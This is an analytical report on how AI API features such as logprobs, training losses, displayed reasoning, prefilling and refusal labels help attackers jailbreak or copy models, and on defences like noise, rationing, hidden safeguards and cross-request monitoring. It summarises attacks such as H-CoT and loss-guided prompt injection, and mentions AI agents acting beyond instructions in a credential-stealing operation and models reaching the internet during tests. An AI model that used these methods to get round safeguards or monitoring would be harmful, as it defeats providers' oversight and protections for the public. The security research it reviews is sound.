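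These results are only indirect evidence about refusals, since the study focused on prompt injection. However, attackers have used logprob feedback successfully both to bypass refusals and to carry out prompt injection, and a training loss provides the same kind of feedback.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted some training settings so that attackers could no longer match the reported losses to individual examples. This change mostly affects customers with a legitimate use for those settings. The researchers argue that the problem is hard to fix without affecting honest customers, who need detailed losses and fine control over the settings to train a model well. Screening the training data is not a reliable alternative, because these jobs look like ordinary ones and an injected instruction may not break any content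 rule.

Other companies' fine-tuning services offer similar control, according to Labunets and colleagues. OpenAI reports training losses too, but it is closing its service.

### Attacks that use displayed reasoning

Before answering, a reasoning model may generate text about whether the request breaks its rules. If the interface shows this text, a caller can see which considerations led the model to refuse or comply.

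Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, tested whether attackers could exploit the reasoning that models display. They wrote 50 requests for criminal methods in ten areas, including terrorism and human trafficking, and presented each as material for teaching police officers, other professionals or students. They then sent the requests with and without an attack based on that reasoning.

| Model | Success rate, requests alone | Success rate, with the attack |
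|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| OpenAI o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

The rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of requests that succeeded at least once. The attack made a large difference only on OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini answered most of the requests without it. Two other attacks on o1 succeeded 1.0% and 32.0% of the time. That suggests the displayed reasoning was useful, but the attacks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

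The version of the API that Kuo and colleagues used didn't show o3-mini's reasoning, so they attacked the model with material based on o1's reasoning. The attack still succeeded 98.0% of the time. Hiding one model's reasoning therefore gives little protection if a similar model's reasoning is visible. Kuo and colleagues suggest that reasoning from the target model would work better, but their figures don't support this. The attack succeeded slightly more often on o3-mini than on o1, although o3-mini was also somewhat less resistant to begin with.

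Kuo and colleagues recommend hiding any reasoning about safety rules. They welcomed that OpenAI had begun to replace the displayed reasoning with "None" for some dangerous requests in the web version of o3-mini. Because the attack carried over between models, they also advise providers to separate any reasoning included in a prompt from the request, and to discard that reasoning if the request is dangerous. They call for training that gives models a deeper understanding of what users intend, because they think safety training is harder for reasoning models.

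They also found that DeepSeek's service often displayed a harmful answer before replacing it with a refusal, so the user could have saved the original. The service showed the model's full reasoning as well.

All of these models are old, and developers have had almost two years to train against the attack. The results are evidence that displayed reasoning can help an attacker, but weaker evidence that current models would fail in the same way.

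### From full reasoning to summaries

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1 from the start. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It also did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison was unhappy with the decision and interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other companies from training on OpenAI's work.

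Since OpenAI never showed o1's raw reasoning, Kuo and colleagues must have built their attack on summaries. A summary can leave out most of the detail and still show an attacker how the model justified answering.

Anthropic and Google initially revealed more of their models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Google made a similar change to Gemini in AI Studio, its website for developers. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers said the raw reasoning had helped them write better prompts and complained that the summaries were useless. Some asked Google to let users choose between the two.

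Anthropic now returns either a summary of a model's reasoning or no readable reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and later models return no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for the summary. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the summary is that the answer can start to appear sooner, but it describes summarising as a way of "preventing misuse".

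A caller could try to get around this by asking the model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Since Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's API has been able to refuse such requests under a separate label, "reasoning_extraction". Honest developers can also trigger this refusal, for instance by asking for a "reasoning" field in JSON output. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation or the evidence for a result instead.

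### Copying the model and getting past refusals

Hiding reasoning can protect a company's investment, its refusals, or both, but Anthropic's label is mainly about the investment. Anthropic's release notes link the label to contract terms that prohibit reverse engineering and duplicating a model's outputs. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the trend towards hiding reasoning to the value of detailed reasoning for distillation.

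Someone copying a model needs a large amount of its reasoning, but this can be about harmless mathematics or programming problems. Someone trying to get past refusals needs much less, but it has to show how the model handles sensitive requests. A provider could therefore protect refusals by hiding only the reasoning about safety, as Kuo and colleagues recommend. This would do almost nothing to prevent copying, because the reasoning about mathematics and programming would still be visible.

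Hiding all of the reasoning may not prevent copying either. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained models to reconstruct detailed reasoning from only the question, the answer and, where available, the summary. The synthetic reasoning closely resembled the original, and the researchers conclude that hiding the original does not stop others from copying a model's reasoning ability. This result provides little evidence about refusals, because plausible reasoning about a mathematics problem does not reveal how a model decides whether to answer a harmful request.

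The two aims overlap when the hidden reasoning is harmful. Struppek and colleagues found that some open-weight models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that hidden reasoning recovered from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models sometimes contained hazardous information even though the visible answer was a refusal. For such requests, the refusal protects the public only while the reasoning stays hidden. Anthropic later added a check on altered conversations, which makes one way of exposing the reasoning harder.

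### What a refusal label gives away

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a classifier's refusals from the model's own. When a classifier declines a request on Claude's API, the customer usually receives a label for the policy area and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five labels:

| Label | Why the classifier declined the request | Charged if refused before any output |
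|---|---|---|
| cyber | It could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | It could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | It could help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | It asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | It falls under another part of the usage policy | No |

The labels help developers decide what to do next. Software can send a request labelled "cyber" to an older Claude model, which may answer it. A request labelled "reasoning_extraction" has no recommended alternative model, so the developer should rewrite the prompt. The labels also help explain false alarms, which can be puzzling because the classifiers check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's support pages, this includes files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user never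 typed can trigger a refusal.

An attacker can read the same label, which shows that a classifier stopped the request and which policy area the classifier covers. Without the label, the attacker might not know whether the classifier or the model's own safety training stopped the request.

The label still conveys much less than a logprob. With five labels and the possibility of none, a refusal can carry at most about 2.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 6). It usually carries less, because someone who asks about malware can already guess that the label will be "cyber". The label also doesn't show how close the request came to getting through, which is what makes logprobs so useful for refining an attack. No published experiment appears to compare attackers who can see the labels with attackers who can't, so the size of the risk is unknown.

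Anthropic has kept the labels but now charges for some refusals. In early June 2026, it stopped charging for requests that it refused before the model wrote anything. By September, it was charging for these refusals again in three of the five categories, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It chose the categories where it had measured few false alarms, so honest customers should rarely have to pay. All refusals also count towards customers' request limits.

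### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Anthropic initially planned not to tell users when one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards took effect. The model's system card, published on 9 June 2026, described restrictions on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems used to train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal state or slightly changing its weights. According to the original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", unlike those for cybersecurity and biology.

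Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, but said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

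These arguments explain the restriction better than they explain the secrecy. Secrecy does help defensively, because people who don't know that a safeguard has acted can't easily work out how to avoid it. But an honest user whose request set it off by mistake would also get a worse answer without knowing it.

Many researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their reasons:

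- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for research in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase the imbalance of power.
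- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hold back people using AI to study diseases.

Some of these objections apply to any restriction on AI research, while others concern only the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* is much milder about the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, which it says may frustrate users but were Anthropic's right to impose. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, but treats the hidden safeguards as a serious mistake. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also feared that the policy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. A researcher who got a poor answer could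 not have told whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and announced that it would visibly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. It also said the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

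Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In a statement to Fortune, it added the national security argument that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their chips and erode the lead of the United States and its allies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

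Visible safeguards at least let users notice and complain about those false alarms. On the day of the reversal, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the request go to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. By September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

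## Removing, adding noise, rationing and monitoring compared

A provider that wants to make an API feature safer has four main options. It can remove the feature, make the numbers it returns less accurate, limit how often customers can use it, or leave it in place and watch for abuse.

| Response | Attacker's information | Attacker's control | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ends the direct leak, though other outputs may reveal the same facts | Ends it | The attacker needs another method |
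| Noise | Less accurate | No change | Higher if repetition can average the noise away |
| Rationing | Less in total, but the same from each request | The same in each request | More time, money or accounts |
| Monitoring | No change until the provider acts | No change until the provider acts | A risk of losing the account |

### Partial restrictions on logprobs and logit bias

Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences in 2024, when they published their extraction of the last layers of two OpenAI models. The simplest was to remove the logit bias. Some customers use it to constrain a model's output or to imitate fine-tuning, so the researchers also suggested replacing it with a block-list. Customers could then forbid certain tokens but not raise or lower a token's score by a chosen amount, and the attack would fail.

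Two other proposals change the model instead of the API. A developer can add a wider layer and a nonlinear step just before the output, so that the outputs no longer fit in a low-dimensional space, but this makes the model less efficient. The developer can instead add false dimensions filled with random numbers that are too small to noticeably affect the replies. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look as if it had 1,024.

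The remaining proposals make extraction harder without preventing it. They include adding noise, limiting the rate of requests, detecting suspicious patterns, and forbidding requests that combine logprobs with a logit bias. OpenAI and Google both restricted such requests. OpenAI had similarly stopped returning logprobs for the customer's prompt in 2023.

Carlini and colleagues measured how well a caller could recover the model's logits under different restrictions. Each extra bit of precision halves the error.

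| What the API allows | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs and a freely chosen logit bias | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| One logprob and only two possible bias values | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| No logprobs, but a freely chosen bias (simplest method) | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| No logprobs, but a freely chosen bias (best method) | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Without logprobs, the caller still sees which token the model picks under each bias, and this gradually reveals the logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering all the logits at one position takes about 25,000 requests with five logprobs and 370,000 with none. The error is 32 times larger without logprobs, but at 18 bits it is still only about 1 part in 262,000. Removing logprobs alone therefore raised the number of requests needed about fifteenfold but did not stop callers from recovering the logits.

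Attackers probably can't reduce that cost much further. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, their best method without logprobs needs less than twice the minimum possible number of requests. They estimated that the full attack is about ten times cheaper when a caller can use logprobs and a logit bias together. By that estimate, measuring the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without that combination would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200, which a competitor could still afford.

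This restriction does little to protect refusals, because the 2024 attacks that used logprobs to get past them didn't need a logit bias. Removing the logit bias entirely may not stop the leak permanently. Carlini and colleagues suggested that the temperature and top-k settings could also reveal logits if callers can set them freely.

### What noise can hide

Suppose the true logprob is −6.91 and the API adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the API draws a new error for every answer, a caller can send the same request n times and take the average, which has a typical error of

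0.5 / √n

The typical error is 0.05 after averaging 100 answers and 0.005 after averaging 10,000. Independent noise therefore forces a caller to send more queries, but a patient caller can still get the information.

The API can instead add the same error each time a request is repeated. If the error is +0.3, the caller sees −6.61 every time, so averaging 100 answers does not reduce the error.

Even fixed noise hides only small differences. In an earlier example, rewording a request made an answer ten times as likely and raised its logprob from −9.21 to −6.91, a difference of 2.30. Each wording has its own fixed error, so the measured difference has a typical error of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the caller will identify the better wording more than 99.9% of the time.

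The noise does hide a rewording that makes the answer only 10% more likely, which raises the logprob by about 0.095. From one answer for each wording, the caller identifies the better wording only about 55% of the time. With 100 answers for each wording and independent noise in each answer, the figure would be about 91%.

Hiding the larger improvement would take much more noise, which would also harm honest customers. An error of 0.5 in a logprob multiplies or divides the probability by about 1.65, so a customer using logprobs to judge the model's confidence might see a true probability of 0.40 as 0.24 or 0.66. An error of 2.3 would multiply or divide it by ten. The provider could add noise to the logits before the model picks its words, but this would also make the replies worse. If it adds noise only to the reported numbers, a caller can still count replies instead.

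Attackers have coped with noise in real systems. GPT-4 Turbo's logprobs varied by accident in 2024, and the training losses Google reported for Gemini were noisy, but both still guided successful attacks.

In preliminary tests on GPT-2, ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues added fixed noise to defend against extraction. They report that more noise makes the last layer harder to recover but the outputs less useful. Storing a model's weights less precisely also adds a kind of noise, but this gave no protection. The researchers needed the same number of requests to recover the width of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model whether its weights were stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits.

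Adding noise can't remove the control that callers get through their inputs. Prefilling and system prompts return no number for the provider to add noise to, and altering the caller's text would break these features for everyone. A logit bias is a number, but OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100, so noise of 0.5 would hardly weaken a strong bias.

### Noise in encrypted traffic

Some of the clearest measurements of noise as a defence come from side channels in the strict sense, where an eavesdropper studies the size and timing of encrypted messages. Researchers have compared how much these channels leak before and after adding noise. The leaks expose users' conversations but do not weaken a model's refusals.

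Many services stream a reply one token at a time. Encryption hides the text of each message but not its length. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives the example of 95- and 93-byte messages carrying the tokens "Port" and "ug". Subtracting the 91 bytes of packaging gives the token lengths, four and two letters. Under ideal conditions, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used sequences of token lengths to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%.

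Cloudflare, which runs AI models and relays requests to other providers, responded by padding every streamed message with a string of random length. Customers didn't have to change their software. Cloudflare also found that the attack's accuracy varied greatly between models and prompts, but it didn't report the accuracy after padding in its post.

Padding hides lengths but not timing. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a faster method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Predictable text therefore arrives faster. In February 2026, Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collected three studies of such leaks. One used timing to identify the topic of conversations on open-source systems with over 90% precision, and could distinguish some specific messages on ChatGPT and Claude.

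In another study, researchers tried to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent from the pattern of correct and incorrect guesses in speculative decoding. Depending on the type of speculative decoding, they were right 77.6% to 100% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 24% to 99.6% at a temperature of 1, compared with 2% for random guessing. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) inferred private details from medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy on an open-source service and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. They found that hiding the signals makes a service less responsive or uses more bandwidth.

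McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their *Whisper Leak* attack on GPT-4o mini. The eavesdropper had to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from among other questions. The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations the eavesdropper catches. A perfect attack scores 100%.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
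|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra characters in every message |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini. Against an attack based only on message sizes, fake messages cut the attack's score on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In simulations, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. But Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six at a time, and the attack on it still scored 91.2%.

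Microsoft nevertheless concluded that, with padding, the attack was no longer a practical risk on its Azure service. The drop was less than five points, but a small drop can matter a lot when the eavesdropper is looking for a rare topic. McDonald and Bar Or projected how many target conversations an eavesdropper could catch with no false alarms if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. The eavesdropper could catch half of them on OpenAI's own service, where the attack on GPT-4o mini scored 98.6%, but only 5% on Microsoft's, where it scored 93.4% before padding. If the eavesdropper tried to catch 10% on Microsoft's service, only 2.3% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

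These are projections from limited data, and the attack improved with more training examples, so Microsoft's conclusion may not hold. It also doesn't carry over to logprobs, because an eavesdropper sees each reply only once, whereas an API customer can repeat a request and average out the noise unless the provider adds the same noise each time.

### Rationing requests

Limits on the number of requests work best against attacks that need many. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 2 million requests to find the width of ada, and up to 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. At 10,000 requests a day, that would take up to 200 days for ada and up to 11 years for each GPT-3.5 model. The same limit would hardly affect attacks on refusals, because the text-only attack described earlier needed fewer than 80 requests on average, and a prefilled reply can work on the first attempt.

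A provider can also ration one feature without restricting the others. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many times a customer could use a logit bias with the same prompt. With five logprobs, each request reveals up to five logits, and the attacker needs at least as many logits as the model has hidden dimensions. To hide that a model has 4,096 hidden dimensions, the provider would therefore limit customers to about 819 such requests per prompt.

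The researchers saw significant drawbacks. The provider would have to keep a record of every customer's requests, and an attacker could open many accounts and spread the requests among them. To prevent this, the provider would have to pool all customers' records, which would create privacy risks.

The same weakness affects limits on repeated harmful requests. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of complying on each independent attempt. If the provider blocks an account after 20 attempts, the attacker succeeds about 18% of the time. If the attacker uses ten accounts and the provider doesn't link them, the attacker gets 200 attempts and succeeds about 87% of the time.

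Strict limits also conflict with the provider's interest in selling more requests. In June 2026, Anthropic raised its API rate limits and moved most organisations to a higher tier. No organisation's limits were lowered.

### Looking for patterns across requests

Monitoring leaves the feature available and relies on the provider to notice misuse. Researchers had proposed detectors for model stealing and other attacks that use many queries, but Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers can often evade them. Monitoring also can't retract an answer the attacker has already received, so it is less effective against prefilling than against a long search.

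Screening each request separately misses attacks that only become visible over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of minor rewordings of a request to see whether any succeeds. It also mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns, in which individual requests may look harmless.

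Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of data retention when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It stores prompts and replies so automated systems can analyse them together. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the rule also applies to the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both models, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The change mainly affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Anthropic was already keeping conversations from its consumer products. By default, its staff can't read the stored API conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep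 it.

OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, though it lets approved customers exclude their content. Anthropic's rule was stricter because customers initially had to accept it to use Fable 5.

Retention lets a provider connect related requests, but Anthropic's explanations of the policy include no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Without these rates, readers can't weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy, or judge how well the monitoring works against attackers who split their requests between accounts.

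### Monitoring data that the customer holds

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep confidential material. Both companies have tried to monitor their traffic without giving staff access to it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, which uses automated software to look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can act on it, but its staff don't see the conversation.

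Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the new system lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system reached public beta in November. Each alert creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or replies for the customer's security team to review. The article also describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report that shows why such monitoring might help. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from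 one session to the next.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if the attacker is a thief with a stolen API key, a dishonest employee, or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. It helps much less if the attacker is the customer. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the arrangement only to eligible organisations, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to their traffic. OpenAI's design addresses the risk more directly because OpenAI also receives a signal.

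Related accounts may also be harder to connect when different companies hold their data. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its systems. An attacker with accounts on both services might therefore look like two unrelated customers.

### When a filter becomes a side channel

A safeguard can itself leak information, because its response depends on something the caller can't otherwise see. Some services, for example, block any reply that repeats the model's training data word for word. The filter protects privacy, but a blocked reply also confirms that the text was in the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) shows that an attacker could use such a filter to recover private cryptographic keys from the training data, even if the model had never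 memorised them.

A yes-or-no response reveals at most one bit, but twenty such responses can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2^20). A filter can therefore leak a long secret over many responses, even though each one seems to reveal almost nothing.

Debenedetti and colleagues found the same problem in how developers prepare training data. Developers often remove duplicates before training, and some also use differential privacy, a method that guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. Removing duplicates first can invalidate that guarantee, because one record's presence may determine whether the developer keeps others.

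These attacks target private data, and the study doesn't show that they help anyone get past refusals. However, a safeguard classifier's response is also visible to the caller, and an attacker can use it to learn which requests get through. Hiding the response would reduce this leak, but it would raise the same objections as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

Rationing and monitoring can leak in similar ways. Carlini and colleagues noted that a provider can't base its limit on logit-bias requests on the model's true width, because anyone who discovered the limit could work out the width. A detector that pools requests from many customers might react differently to a request because another customer has already sent a similar one, which would reveal something about that customer's activity. Debenedetti and colleagues list this kind of query filtering among their side channels and warn that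 it could let an attacker extract other users' queries.

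## What closing a feature costs customers, auditors and researchers

Most people used the withdrawn features legitimately. Customers relied on them for routine work, outside auditors used them to check what providers were serving, and safety researchers used them to look for hidden faults. Many customers now have workable substitutes, but auditors and independent researchers have lost more.

### Substitutes for customers

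Logprobs are especially useful for classification. Suppose a company asks a model whether incoming messages are fraudulent, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.45 for three of them. If the API returns only the most likely answer, the company sees yes, yes and no. With logprobs, it can block the first message and send the other two to a person, because both probabilities are close to 0.5. OpenAI's 2023 guide to logprobs recommended setting confidence thresholds this way.

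Without logprobs, the company could ask about each message repeatedly and count the answers, but it would need about 100 replies to estimate the 0.55 with a typical error of 0.05. Asking the model to state its confidence takes far fewer requests. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated confidence usually matched their accuracy better than their answer probabilities did, often halving the error. Because many of the models didn't return logprobs, the researchers estimated those probabilities from ten replies per question. Their result therefore doesn't show whether stated confidence is also better than exact logprobs.

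Logprobs may also be less useful for models that reason before answering. The reasoning often settles the answer, so the model may give its final "yes" a probability close to 1 even if it could easily have reasoned its way to "no".

Customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and steer the text, and Finlayson and colleagues warned that removing it could make an API much less useful. Structured output can replace logit bias when the model has to choose from a fixed list. For ordinary prose, customers can tell the model to avoid a word, but this may not always work.

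Structured output also replaces prefilling well when a customer needs a fixed format. In place of forced tool use, Anthropic recommends strict tool use or structured output, but neither guarantees that the model will call the tool. Software that needs a call every time must now also handle an ordinary text reply.

The main substitute for fine-tuning is to put instructions and examples in the prompt. This used to be expensive at scale because customers pay for the examples in every request. At Claude Fable 5.1's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, sending 10,000 tokens of examples a million times would cost $100,000. If the API can reuse a stored copy of the examples, the price falls to $0.25 per million tokens, or $2,500 in total, plus the cost of storage. OpenAI's claim that prompting has become cheaper is therefore plausible for many uses. It is less convincing for a customer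 with thousands of specialised examples, who may have to fine-tune an open-weight model instead.

### Checking what a provider serves

A provider can change a model without telling its customers, and logprobs make small changes easy to see. If the probability of a particular first token rises from 0.40 to 0.42 overnight, a customer with logprobs might notice after one request. Without logprobs, the customer would have to sample about 4,800 replies on each day for the difference to be twice its standard error. Logprobs also vary a little when nothing has changed, so the customer must first learn how much variation is normal.

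Finlayson and colleagues showed that complete sets of probabilities can also indicate what kind of change the provider made. In the toy model described earlier, the third logit always equals the sum of the first two. If the provider adds a hidden prompt or retrains only the earlier layers, the logits change but still follow this rule. If it retrains the whole model, the rule no longer holds. The researchers expected a LoRA update to have its own recognisable effect, but they left the search for an efficient test to later work.

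An experiment tested the idea on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model. An output from one version fitted that version's rules but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. The same test could expose a company that resells an open-weight model in breach of its licence, though the company could evade it by fine-tuning the model slightly.

For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that learning the rules would cost between $410 and $2,724 with logprobs, depending on how consistent the API's outputs were, and $16,384 without logprobs. These estimates assume that the API accepts a logit bias, so the limits that OpenAI and Google introduced in 2024 to stop model extraction also made this kind of audit harder.

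Customers can still detect a substitution from text alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta released. They found that 11 of the 31 services produced a different distribution of text. A service might have compressed the weights to save money, which need not be fraud, but customers might still want to know.

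This test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for GPT or Claude. They can detect a change by comparing today's replies with last month's, but they can't confirm that the provider was serving the advertised model in the first place.

### Why evaluators want the attackers' tools

Safety evaluators want to know how a model would behave if its usual protections failed. In the earlier invented example, a model complied with 1.8% of harmful requests normally and with 90% when its reply was prefilled with an agreeing opening. An evaluator who can't prefill replies can measure only the 1.8% rate. The 90% rate still matters after the provider removes prefilling, because someone who stole the weights could prefill replies, and a model can also start acting harmfully on its own during a long task.

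Fine-tuning helps evaluators estimate the most harm a model could do. A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it, and training away the refusals helps show whether it can. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its GPT-OSS models. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the result was still less capable than o3, one of its closed models.

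Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general case in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Black-box tests cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs and give little insight into why a failure happened. With white-box access, auditors can also inspect the model's weights and internal states and fine-tune it, which lets them search for failures more efficiently and can uncover abilities that ordinary tests miss. They add a third kind, access to information such as the training data, code and internal test results. An audit that finds nothing wrong using weak tools is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

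Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument to the timing of tests, pointing out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind that year's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

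Deeper access could leak secrets or give more people dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues reply that providers can limit the access to vetted auditors and protect it, for instance by letting them run tests remotely without copying the weights, having them work in a secure room, and binding them with contracts.

Tests can be dangerous even when the testers have been vetted. The UK AI Security Institute ran cyberattack tests on OpenAI models with the safeguard classifiers switched off, to measure the models' underlying ability. The models also had internet access, to make the conditions more like a real attack. OpenAI lists these tests among several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations. It says the reduced safeguards did not reflect ordinary use.

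### The arrangements of 2026

Providers began to give a few organisations deeper access in 2026. Early that year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR got more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

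An outside review can also find flaws in a developer's evidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

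In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
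|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can use staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently |
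| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

These terms come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused. The full version of its findings goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

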